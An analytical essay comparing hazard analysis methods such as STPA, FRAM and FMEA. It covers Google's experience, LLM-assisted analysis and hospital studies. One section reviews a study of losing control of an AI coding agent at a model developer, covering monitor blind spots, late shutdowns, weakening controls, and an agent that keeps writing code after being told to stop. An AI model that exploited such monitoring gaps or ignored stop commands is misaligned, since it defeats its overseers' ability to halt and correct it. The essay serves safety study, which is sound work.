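The most specific claim about prevented failures comes from a pilot study described in a 2021 Google document by Falzone and Thomas, which Mylius (2025) quotes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and identified defects. Doing the analysis beforehand "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Mylius quotes the sentence a second time with the words "4 other major incidents". This may mean that the pilot started from one known outage and went on to explain others, but that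 is only a guess.

Mylius doesn't report how Google decided which incidents would have been prevented. Someone must have matched the defects with past incidents, which leaves room for hindsight. They must also have assumed that Google would have fixed each defect in time. That assumption is doubtful, because Thomas and colleagues say that STPA has "several times" identified critical flaws that led to a major outage weeks later. Such predictions would be the best evidence for STPA if Google published the dated findings alongside the outages. They would also show that Google was warned and didn't act fast enough.

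Google's analyses have become shorter. Klein says in the podcast that his colleagues rarely complete one, usually because they find so much in the first 20%. The team found the seven flaws in the road-closure system by analyzing about a fifth of its control structure. At the same rate, the rest would contain another 28. The true number is probably lower, since the team presumably began with the most important parts, but the analysis gives no reason to think it is zero.

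*STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) went further in this direction, applying the method to an internal programme that selects training material on generative AI. The analysis took two facilitators and a programme owner about 50 hours over four months. They called the result accurate but "not exhaustive". They found, among other things, that the programme needed better ways to assess the effect of the training and to get comments on its content. Feedback was again missing, although a good manager might have noticed this without a diagram.

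When an analysis is partial, it is important to choose the right part. Many safety engineers avoid ranking scenarios by probability, because reliable estimates need a lot of data. Klein's team instead considers how many ways a scenario could come about and how much it would cost to prevent. Cost is a sensible criterion for choosing among repairs, but the number of ways is less reliable because it rises if an analyst splits one cause into three.

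### Unknown unknowns

Google says that STPA reveals unknown unknowns, which its overview of the method defines as "risks of which you are unaware and not actively seeking". Klein and colleagues describe STPA's output as a comprehensive list of the ways a system can have a loss.

Whether the first claim is true depends on who was unaware. Neither the developers of the road-closure system nor the reviewers who approved the design knew about the flaw, so in that sense it was an unknown unknown. But they already had the facts they needed to find it. They knew that requests can fail and that the system compared one list with the next, and they discovered the flaw when a question led them to put the two together. Klein calls STPA a "question-prompting engine", which seems a fair description, since it finds failures that people could have worked out but had not thought to.

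STPA can miss some failures because of choices made in its first two steps. Klein confirmed on the podcast that analysts have to think of the unacceptable outcomes themselves. If they leave out a loss, they don't look for the ways it could happen. A missing box or arrow in the control structure has a similar effect. For example, Anthropic's staff believed that their hacking tests had no internet connection. A diagram based on their description would have had no arrow from the model to outside systems, so an analyst would not have checked commands along that path for the four types of unsafe control action. A more careful analyst would have added a controller to keep the environment sealed and asked what feedback it received about whether the seal was intact, which STPA encourages but doesn't guarantee.

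The analysts also need to know how the parts behave. In the rightsizer case, somebody had to know that the usage calculation was complicated enough to go wrong. If nobody understands a component, the analysts can still write that its output might be wrong, but that scenario will be too vague to show which monitor to build.

The claim that the list is comprehensive is hard to reconcile with Google's own practice of stopping after about a fifth of the work. Even a full analysis would be comprehensive only for the losses and the control structure that the analysts started with.

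Google has analysed dozens of systems with STPA, some of them years ago, and it investigates its outages thoroughly. It could therefore measure how often STPA misses the cause of an outage, by checking whether the cause of each later outage in those systems was on the list from the earlier analysis. The same records would show how many scenarios engineers had to examine for each one that mattered. Google has published neither figure, so its evidence consists of successes that it selected itself.

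### Teaching the method

STPA has been harder to spread at Google than one would expect from its results. Klein says he used to be an "STPA hater". The company's first class, in 2021, had 40 people. Instructors then used standard examples from physical engineering, such as the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed because its computer registered leg vibration as a touchdown and shut off the engines. Software engineers found these examples interesting but did not see how they applied to their work. In an abstract for MIT's *2024 STAMP Workshop Program (Virtual)* (2024), Holthaus says such examples could even make people sceptical of the method's value.

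Google next tried a two-day workshop on control structures alone. Seven participants modelled seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to give useful comments. The hardest thing to teach was the right level of abstraction. A typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, while the software may have millions of lines of code. The analysis produces platitudes if the boxes are too broad and takes too long to finish if they are too narrow. Holthaus concludes that people need time, practice and expert guidance to learn this.

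A three-day workshop followed, covering all four steps with a real Google system as the example. It filled up within days of the announcement, but only about half of those registered came. Attendees enjoyed it, but most did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google has since added 30- and 60-minute tutorials and begun work on a course of short videos, in which engineers do each step for their own system right after watching it. Holthaus gives no results for the video course.

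Google's three-day workshop may be too short. Thomas says proper training takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction, after which participants must show that they can analyse a real system. The workshop would have provided roughly half of those hours. Engineers also have other work, and an analysis that takes weeks competes for their time with features that somebody is waiting for. An AI developer that wanted to use STPA would probably do better to start with one experienced facilitator and one product than to send a hundred people on a course.

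Lack of skill can ruin an analysis without anyone noticing for a long time. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a US government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented and used the right vocabulary, but the project was not producing the results its sponsors expected. The auditors scored it on 70 items from a new industry standard, from 0 for "not addressed" to 3 for "fully addressed". The project got 0 on 57 items, 1 on ten and 2 on one, and the other two did not apply. It had no experienced facilitator, no formal training for the team, and no plan for reviewing the work. The auditors acknowledge that the standard came out only in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start.

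Both auditors have a stake in the method. Thomas helped develop STPA, and Young created a version of it for security. They say that without the standard, people might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work". Their diagnosis is plausible, since a team that skips most of a procedure has not really tested it. But if bad results are always blamed on the team, no project could show that the method itself had failed. To find out whether it had, researchers would have to judge the analysts' competence before they knew the result.

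## Hazard analysis of an AI coding agent inside a developer

Google's published analyses mostly concern ordinary software. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a company that develops AI models and uses one of them to write its code. This agent can change the company's software, possibly including the tools that train and test later models. The paper examines how staff could lose control of the agent, meaning that they could no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt its changes in time to prevent serious harm.

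The company is a composite that the researchers built from public documents, mainly safety frameworks and risk reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together with Californian and European law. They gave it a reasonable set of safeguards. The agent works under technical restrictions, and staff review its code before adding it to the shared codebase. AI monitors read its sessions and pass a small share to human reviewers. At Anthropic, that share is about thirty summaries a week. The researchers then examined what could still go wrong with these safeguards in place.

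### Controls without an owner

Cody Fleming developed Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) at MIT for systems that exist only as a plan. Analysts read a description of how the system is supposed to work and check whether every control has someone to carry it out, something to act on, and feedback about the result. They also check whether anyone is responsible for each safety task and whether the controllers coordinate. If the description leaves something out, they record the gap instead of guessing what the planners meant.

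AI developers don't publish a single description of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public documents. It contains 21 control relationships, in which they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents were fairly detailed on monitoring and code review but much less so on who sets the rules. Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources the model may use
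- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing or restricting the model, or switching to a weaker trusted one, when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The most important gap for a monitoring suite is that nobody is responsible for pausing the model. Without someone who has the authority to do this, even a correct alarm may be ignored, as the unease of OpenAI's testers was before the GPT-4o update.

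The researchers' table also has gaps in feedback. An executive safety officer can let staff use a model before a full audit is finished, but the documents do not specify what information the officer receives about that decision. The documents also describe an offline monitor that reads records of past sessions, but they do not say who receives its findings. A developer could answer both questions by asking its own staff.

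Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in the public record, and that a company may have owners it hasn't disclosed. One gap also seems narrower than they suggest. Their table gives the safety officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, although they report that a named person can expand a model's deployment and no counterpart can contract it. The public record still names no owner for pausing a model already in use.

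### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, the researchers drew a simple control structure with an oversight team, a software engineer, the agent and the codebase. They identified 22 unsafe control actions from seven commands. Mylius had earlier concluded that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

One of the seven commands lets the oversight team shut down a running copy of the agent. This command is unsafe if it comes after the agent has produced something harmful. Carlucci and colleagues give two causes. The first is a procedural delay, in which the team knows that it should stop the agent but the company's decision process takes too long. The second is late or missing feedback, in which the evidence exists but waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team.

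The delays add up. The public documents suggest that human review begins around 30 minutes after an interaction ends. Suppose the agent finishes one interaction, goes straight on to related work, and takes three actions a minute. If the team then needs 45 minutes to get approval for a shutdown, the agent takes

(30 + 45) × 3 = 225

further actions before it stops. An instant alert would save 90 of them, but the other 135 happen while people decide. A better monitor therefore solves only part of the problem, and the company also has to let someone stop the agent without waiting for approval.

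The monitor's accuracy could look perfect because it flagged the right session. The missing metric is the time between the harmful action and the shutdown. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking the time from alert to intervention, but that leaves out the 30 minutes before the alert. A drill with a harmless planted failure could measure the whole delay.

The paper's appendix gives two more reasons the shutdown command could come too late. The alert may be buried in routine data, or automated systems may already have picked up the harmful code. In the second case, a faster shutdown isn't enough, because someone also has to find and undo what the code has changed.

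The researchers' list of hazards includes an agent that works faster than oversight can respond. That hazard seems to fit the late command better than any other on the list, but their table doesn't link the two, so anyone who searched the table for the hazard would miss this example. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards.

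### Faults in the monitoring itself

A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios from the unsafe control actions. The researchers report that the scenarios were independently verified but too specific to be useful, so they had a separate copy of the model group them into 35 general types. Several of these types concern the monitoring suite, and together they cover all four kinds of blind spot.

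| Type of scenario | What the suite would show | Kind of blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| The team's list of threats does not include the harm that occurs | Nothing, because no check looks for it | Missing metric |
| A metric tracks something related to the property that matters | A good score while the property gets worse | Misleading metric |
| A classifier meets unfamiliar content and fails to flag it | Few flags, as if the agent were behaving well | Misleading metric |
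| Evidence waits in a queue | A correct alert after the harm | Late signal |
| An alert is buried in routine data | A correct alert that nobody reads | Ignored signal |
| Important information is missing from the usual display | Normal readings, unless someone looks elsewhere | Ignored signal |

These types apply to almost any monitored system, so they are more useful as questions to ask about each metric than as findings.

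The table's links between scenarios and commands are also incomplete. It connects the misleading-metric scenario to decisions by the engineer and the agent, but not to the oversight team's decision to stop the agent. A misleading metric could just as easily lead that team to do nothing. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a language model can skew which scenarios analysts consider, and they treat the results as candidates, not a complete list.

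### Why tests of the model would miss most of this

Two companies might use the same model, but one can stop it within two minutes while the other needs two hours. The model would get the same scores at both on any test of its abilities or tendencies, because the difference is in the people and systems around it. A missing owner or an unread alert wouldn't affect the scores either.

Carlucci and colleagues go too far when they write that model tests would reveal none of their findings. One of their unsafe control actions is the agent continuing to write code after the engineer has told it to stop, and one type of scenario attributes this to a learned bias toward finishing tasks. A tester could check for this by giving the model a task, telling it to stop partway through, and seeing whether it continues.

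According to the public documents behind the analysis, developers test the model, have people attack their monitoring systems, and run trials in which an agent attempts sabotage. A sabotage trial could expose a slow shutdown if it continued until a person had stopped the agent. The paper compares its methods with tests of the model but not with these trials, so it is unclear how much a hazard analysis would add at a company that already runs them.

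### Controls that loosen together

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, deals with harm that can occur even when nothing has failed. Analysts divide the work into functions and record what starts each one, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it and how time limits it. One function's output can feed or regulate another, so variation in one can spread to others. The analysts then ask what would happen if several functions all performed acceptably but not well.

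Carlucci and colleagues analyzed six functions. Developers assign work to the agent, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated checks decide whether to accept it, and monitors examine the sessions. The other two functions provide the infrastructure and set the policies. The monitors run after a session ends, so their risk score may arrive after reviewers have accepted the code. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns. In one, reviewers read the agent's explanation before they judge its code. In another, tests and documentation written by the agent gradually become the standard for judging its later work.

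In a third pattern, several controls weaken at the same time over weeks and months. Staff grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but the controls weaken together because the decisions all respond to the same pressures, such as productivity targets, tiresome alerts and growing trust in the agent.

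Small declines in several checks can combine to let many more harmful changes through. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful changes together let through 0.1%. If each check loosens until it misses 20%, they let through 0.8% (0.2³), eight times as many. The staff responsible for each check see only its catch rate fall from 90% to 80%.

Some metrics wouldn't change even if reviews became much shorter. Reviewers with 100 hours a week can spend 15 minutes on each of 400 changes, but only 5 minutes on each of 1,200. In both cases the dashboard would correctly show that people reviewed 100% of the changes. Six months without an alert is also a poor reason to delete a monitoring rule. If a failure happens once a year on average, even a perfect rule for it has about a 61% chance of producing no alerts in that time.

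Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, the amount of code the agent writes relative to reviewers' capacity, and the quality of a sample of reviews. These measures would fill gaps in a suite that only records whether each control exists. A developer could also plant the same kinds of failure every few months and see whether the controls still catch them.

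The researchers have not confirmed that controls are loosening at any AI developer. FRAM analysts are meant to observe how people actually work, but the researchers had only documents about how the work is supposed to be done. Uninvestigated alerts at some of Microsoft's cloud services suggest that the pressure to loosen controls exists elsewhere.

### A monitor tuned to the previous model

A new model can suddenly make the controls unsuitable. Staff set the alert thresholds by watching the old model, and the new one may behave differently or do things the old one could not. The controls could become unsuitable in this way if a company gave employees the new model before finishing its tests or updating the monitors.

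The readings might even improve after the upgrade. Suppose 50 in every 10,000 sessions with the old model contained a problem and the monitor caught 80% of them, raising 40 flags. With the new model, it raises 20. The new model may have halved the number of problems, or there may still be 50, of which the monitor now catches only 40%. A team that expects the new model to be better will probably assume the first. The team could find out by planting known problems in sessions with the new model and counting how many the monitor catches.

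The best support for this pattern is that OpenAI needed a new monitor for its long-task model because the company's earlier controls checked actions one at a time.

FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it isn't designed to analyse an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. None of the four patterns requires such an agent. FRAM also assumes that technology behaves consistently. The researchers had to set this assumption aside because an AI agent's output varies as much as a person's.

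The researchers discarded some of their initial patterns and explain why. One was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards, and another was ordinary software quality management under a different name. This filtering makes the remaining four a little more credible.

### Which findings to check first

A developer who took over this analysis would get an unranked list of about 50 gaps, 22 unsafe control actions, 35 types of scenario and four patterns. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank them because they had no data on how often things go wrong or how serious the results are. They also haven't confirmed that any of the findings occurs in practice. This restraint is sensible, but the developer, like Google's teams, still has to choose a few items from a long list.

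Analysts can start with the hazards that are quickest to check. A conversation is enough to find out who can pause the model, and a short drill is enough to time a shutdown, but measuring whether controls have loosened takes months of records. This order quickly removes items that turn out not to be problems, though it doesn't put the worst hazards first.

A language model may rank the list poorly. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on hazard analyses from the car industry. The models had to rate how often a situation occurs, how severe the harm would be, and how easily people could control it. These ratings determine the safety class. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives every class equal weight. The method was not STPA, and all 3,000 cases in the benchmark involved unintended drive force or torque.

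When asked to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly put 41.0% of the cases that needed safety measures into the class with no special safety requirements, compared with 14.9% when they were not asked. If models make similar errors with AI hazards, a developer who let a model shorten its list of hazards could lose serious ones before any person saw them.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are better at describing hazards than at rating them. This is true on average, but the models did poorly on one part of the description. They identified almost everyone at risk, yet the best score for tracing how the hazardous event would arise in the given situation was only 0.200 out of 1. The researchers found that the descriptions often left out crucial details of the situation. A reviewer might miss these omissions because the text still reads like a competent analysis.

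### Language models as analysts

Early attempts to have language models do STPA went badly. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) describes an example in which ChatGPT was given the *STPA Handbook* and asked for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. It proposed "Thermal Control System Malfunction", which is a component failure, not a state of the whole system.

Results in 2025 were mixed. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft braking system from the handbook, with the losses and hazards already written. The model produced 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

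The 49 is less impressive than it looks, because 22 of those scenarios concerned hazards from other systems, such as a satellite that can't collect scientific data. The handbook chapter also uses examples from these systems, and the researchers had included their hazards in the prompt. The raters called all 22 correct and useful. Only 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) were both useful and about hazards of the aircraft. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the ratings by arguing that a scenario need not be tied to a particular command, but a scenario about a satellite failure doesn't help someone design an aircraft's brakes. They also acknowledge that the case was very small and that the model may have seen the handbook in training.

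GPT-4o did better at checking whether an analysis was consistent. It found a missing link in the handbook between a hazard, unnecessary exposure of non-patients to radiation, and the obvious resulting loss, injury to a patient or non-patient. This check would also be useful for the tables by Carlucci and colleagues, where some links seem to be missing.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without an analyst's help. Neither model used systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier answers. The second failure is serious in STPA because each step builds on the last.

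### An analysis tool that analyses itself

More recent tools rely less on the model to cover every case. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that type doesn't apply. It can still write something useless, but it can't silently skip a type. Fleming, who developed STECA, co-wrote the paper.

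They also applied STPA to the tool itself, which they call "meta-STPA". An analysis tool can cite a safety standard that doesn't exist or switch models between runs without notifying anyone. The researchers derived 29 rules from such hazards. Twenty-one govern what the tool writes, and eight govern the system around it, for example by requiring a log of every model call.

The researchers tested whether the rules follow from the tool's design by having language models analyse a description of the tool, then searching the results for keywords associated with each rule. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight machinery rules. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, covered 12 writing rules and three machinery rules. The stronger pair also covered all eight machinery rules for a second tool, which reviews code. Tests on ordinary hardware rarely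 matched any of the machinery rules.

But the stronger models had all 29 rules in their instructions during both analyses, so they may have been repeating some of them. The weaker pair found six of the eight machinery rules in a run with no rules in the instructions, which suggests that repetition is not the whole explanation.

Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the models' ability was the limiting factor, but part of the difference between the pairs may reflect how much each pair wrote, because longer text gives a keyword search more to match. When they lengthened the description of the tool without adding any components, matches for the machinery rules rose from three to eight.

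A separate experiment tested whether the rules changed the tool's behaviour. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations or skipped types of unsafe control action, and graded the responses from 0 to 2. The 21 writing rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference, and neither did adding the eight machinery rules. This is good evidence that specific instructions prevent the faults they describe, but it doesn't show that the analyses found more real hazards.

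The researchers report that a first run suggested the tool covered more of the machinery rules as its instructions became stricter, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the test with the models' randomness reduced. Their paper has no comparison with human experts.

Such a comparison matters because the models produced lists of very different lengths. On three conventional systems, including an infusion pump and a car's emergency brake, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The longer list may only divide the same hazards more finely, and an engineer who knows the system would have to go through all 183 to find out.

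## Comparisons of hazard analysis methods and teams

Researchers can test whether a longer list of hazards is better by having different people analyse the same system and comparing their lists. They have done this with student engineers, a car's braking system and two hospital processes. None of these studies involved an AI model, but AI developers who have just finished a hazard analysis also need to know how much is missing from their list.

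### FMEA and fault trees

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Analysts divide a system into components, or a process into steps, and list how each one could fail and how that failure would affect the whole. Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for a missile programme, works from the top down. Analysts start with one bad outcome, such as a train door opening between stations, and ask what could cause it. They connect the causes with AND or OR, then trace each cause back until they reach basic events. The tree shows the smallest combinations of events that would produce the outcome.

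An FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, so it can miss harm that requires two failures together. Fault trees cover combinations of failures, but only for outcomes that someone has chosen to analyze. Both methods mainly cover parts that break, whereas STPA also covers harm from parts that work as intended.

FMEA suits a search for blind spots in one respect, which is that analysts rate how hard each failure would be to detect. They also rate its severity and likelihood, usually all on scales from 1 to 10. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) used scales from 1 to 5 for a car that brakes automatically. It rated a software fault that stops the driver from taking over the brakes 5 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 4 for detection,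 which gives 80 out of a possible 125.

Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection ratings can rank a failure that the monitors would miss below one that they often catch. If an AI developer rates a rare, severe failure that no monitor would show at 9 × 2 × 10 = 180, and a common, milder failure that the monitors often catch at 5 × 8 × 5 = 200, the second failure gets attention first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, also object that the ratings are only ranks, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. One extra point of severity adds 64 to the score of a failure rated 3 × 8 × 8 but only 24 to that of one rated 8 × 3 × 8, although both start at 192.

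A team looking for blind spots could skip the multiplication, sort the failures by detection rating, and start with the severe ones that are hardest to detect. It would first have to agree whether a high rating means easy or hard to detect, because confusing the two would put the worst blind spots at the bottom of the list. Sulaman and colleagues define 5 as a very high chance that current checks will detect the problem, but in their worked example a 4 means a chance of only 20–39%.

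### Three techniques, 21 students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and a collision warning system for aircraft. Between them, the groups applied each technique once to each system. For each technique, the groups had two hours of training and up to two hours for the analysis, and each group then agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

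| Technique | Mean share of all requirements reported | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but also took the longest. It yielded 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time, or about 10% more per minute. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more requirements with more time. The differences in effectiveness between all three techniques were statistically significant, even though each technique had only three results.

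The first column compares only the lengths of the techniques' lists of requirements. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements from each technique by the number from all three. The shares add up to 100%, so either no requirement appeared under two techniques or the researchers counted repeats separately. The column can't show what share of the necessary requirements each technique found, because the researchers had no independent list of those.

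STPA led FMEA by only seven percentage points in the share of requirement types (such as "missing input" or "wrong output") that groups found. This share doesn't rise when a group splits one requirement into three.

The students had little experience of safety analysis, so the times are better evidence about beginners than about professionals. The experiment also had no planted failures, so it doesn't show which technique is best at finding known flaws.

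### A car that brakes by itself

Sulaman and colleagues found less difference between the methods. They studied a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver does not react. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. A second, who had not reviewed those results, then used FMEA on the same documents. The researchers roughly estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

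STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Together they found 30 different ones, eight of them only in the FMEA. Sulaman and colleagues report that the lists had 13 hazards in common, which is the overlap counted from the FMEA list. Counted from the STPA list, the overlap is 11, because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries.

The types of hazard were also similar, and both methods found many software problems. STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for messages that arrive late or not at all, because it requires analysts to ask whether each command could be late or missing. Neither method found a hazard that the researchers classed as human error. They suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but that is only partly convincing, since the driver has to respond to the warning and can intervene in the braking. Two analysts working from the same technical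 description could easily both have overlooked the driver.

The comparison had only one analyst per method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. The analyst who used FMEA cited 20 years of experience in industry, and the one who used STPA had five years in research. A different pair of analysts might have produced a clear win for either method.

### The claim that STPA finds everything

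Leveson and Thomas (2018) claim in the *STPA Handbook* that, in all the evaluations they know of, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. An earlier guide, the *STPA Primer*, calls the causes found with STPA "a superset" of those found with other techniques.

The Stuttgart experiment contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners. The eight hazards that only the FMEA contained are evidence against the claim of completeness, but they are not conclusive, because Sulaman and colleagues matched hazards, whereas the handbook refers to causes. Leveson and Thomas could also reasonably reply that neither study used expert STPA analysts, but that would mean the result depends on the analyst as well as the method.

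Sulaman and colleagues note that people who helped develop STPA also carried out the earlier comparisons with bottom-up methods. They describe two comparisons that favoured STPA. In one, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA found all the causes in the official fault trees and some others. In the other, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, it found 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents. These results are more relevant than those from students because they compare STPA with professional analyses of real systems. But the STPA analyses came after the official ones, and a second analysis by any method might have found something new.

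The handbook also mentions cases in which the analysts did not know about an accident that had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. This design avoids hindsight bias, but Leveson and Thomas don't identify the accidents or say how many teams there were or how long their lists were. They refer readers to presentations from MIT's workshops on the method.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, compared FMEA, fault trees, STPA and two other methods for digital controls in nuclear plants. It concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards of such systems and suggested combining two existing ones. Sandia National Laboratories then developed a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees. This work suggests that engineers working on nuclear plants saw a use for the older methods. It does not refute the handbook, since a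 method could find the most causes and still give too little information about their consequences.

Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, report that participants in STPA seminars and workshops found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The participants were 59 employees of the US nuclear regulator. Again, STPA had the advantage of being applied second, and the lead author co-wrote the STPA handbook. The staff were concerned that the quality of an analysis depends on the analysts' competence, and that the regulator had no criteria for judging that competence.

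### Two teams with the same method

People's results can differ for reasons other than competence. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) describes a test in which two qualified teams used the same method to analyse how adult patients are given vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing if the dose is wrong. The teams came from two hospitals in the same English trust. Each had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse, and held four 90-minute meetings.

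The teams drew similar maps of the process and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Part of the difference reflects who was on each team. The second team had four pharmacists and included a pharmacy review twice in its map. The first had a laboratory manager and was the only one to make laboratory analysis a separate step.

The teams also disagreed about how urgent the failures that both had listed were. The first team gave "wrong patient identified" a priority number of 12, and the second gave the equivalent failure 168. The second team's numbers for all the shared failures added up to nearly four times the first team's. The teams' lists of the five most urgent failures did not overlap, so the hospitals would have started with different repairs depending on which team they asked.

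The teams' detection and severity ratings for the shared failures differed significantly. The disagreement about detection matters most for planning a monitoring suite. Although both teams worked for the same organisation, they disagreed about how likely its staff were to notice a given mistake. An AI developer's staff make the same kind of judgement when they say that a monitor would catch a failure, though they can test theirs by planting a failure.

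### Checking the lists against recorded incidents

Two teams can agree and both be wrong, so Shebl and colleagues also compared the lists with an outside record. They took reports about the two antibiotics from the trust's incident database for the three years to January 2009 and excluded those outside the scope of the FMEA. Of the 22 remaining incidents, 13 (59%) involved a type of failure that the teams had identified. Of the other nine, seven involved a missed dose and two involved a prescription that gave the wrong route for the drug.

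Missed doses were the most common failure in the reports, yet neither team listed them. The first team noted that an unclear change to a prescription could leave the patient with no dose, but it recorded this as an effect of another failure, not as a failure in itself. If the researchers had accepted that as a match, the share of incidents covered would have risen from 59% to 91%. Such scores depend heavily on how strictly someone matches the list to the reports.

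STPA might have helped here, because an analyst would have had to ask what happens if the nurse doesn't give the drug. Nobody tried STPA on this process, but the example shows why it helps to ask a fixed question at every step, even when the answer seems obvious.

The incident database is incomplete. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems caught only about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found by reviewing patients' records. The true share of failures that the teams anticipated could therefore be higher or lower than 59%. It may well be lower, because staff can't report failures they don't notice, and colleagues with the same experience are unlikely to think of those failures in a workshop.

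The researchers also showed the results to staff who had declined to join the teams. Only three of 56 replied, all consultants. One pointed out that the lists left out important failures, such as not checking for allergies. The incident reports already existed when the teams met, so the teams could have read them first, as Shebl and colleagues recommend.

### A warfarin service

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods in a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One was a version of FMEA for healthcare, and the other was the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks questions such as "What would happen if the clinic didn't get its list of patients?" Each method had its own workshop group of three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and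 a software developer. Both groups had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of the service's tasks.

The SWIFT group identified 61 risks in two hours. The FMEA group, which also had to rate its risks, identified 72 in six hours, including a lunch break. Only 17 of the 61 SWIFT risks had a full match in the FMEA, and another 11 had a partial match. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all.

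The service also had records from investigations of past incidents, staff interviews, observation and meetings of its governance board. These pointed to communication with other health services, especially patients' family doctors, as a key problem, but both workshops largely missed it. Neither workshop mentioned hygiene, the safe handling of needles, or possible mismatches between a patient's paper and electronic records.

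Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to the shared diagram, which covered only the steps the service controlled and so couldn't show a problem between two organisations. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because it didn't fit the structure, and it never reached the final list. Even so, nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

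Most hospitals don't use a second method that might correct the first. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used only one method, and FMEA was by far the most common. Lack of time is one likely reason. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in hospital care for children and adolescents proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight analyses. Seven of the other 11 did not go ahead because the participants had no time.

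### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between two lists of failures can give a rough estimate of how many failures both lists missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and put them back. If half of the next catch has marks, the researchers probably marked about half of the fish in the lake.

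Suppose a system has N possible failures. Team A finds a of them, team B finds b, and m are on both lists. If team B is just as likely to find a failure whether or not team A found it, B should find the same share of A's failures as of all failures:

m / a = b / N, and so N = a × b / m.

If the teams find 24 and 18 failures with 12 in common, the estimated total is 24 × 18 / 12 = 36. Together they have found 24 + 18 − 12 = 30, so about six remain. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the total a 95% range from about 30, which would mean that none remain, to about 43.

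The same formula gives these results for the three studies that matched two lists. For their own study, Potts and colleagues used a version adjusted for small samples and counted each partial match as half a match.

| Comparison | Length of each list | In common | Found by at least one | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
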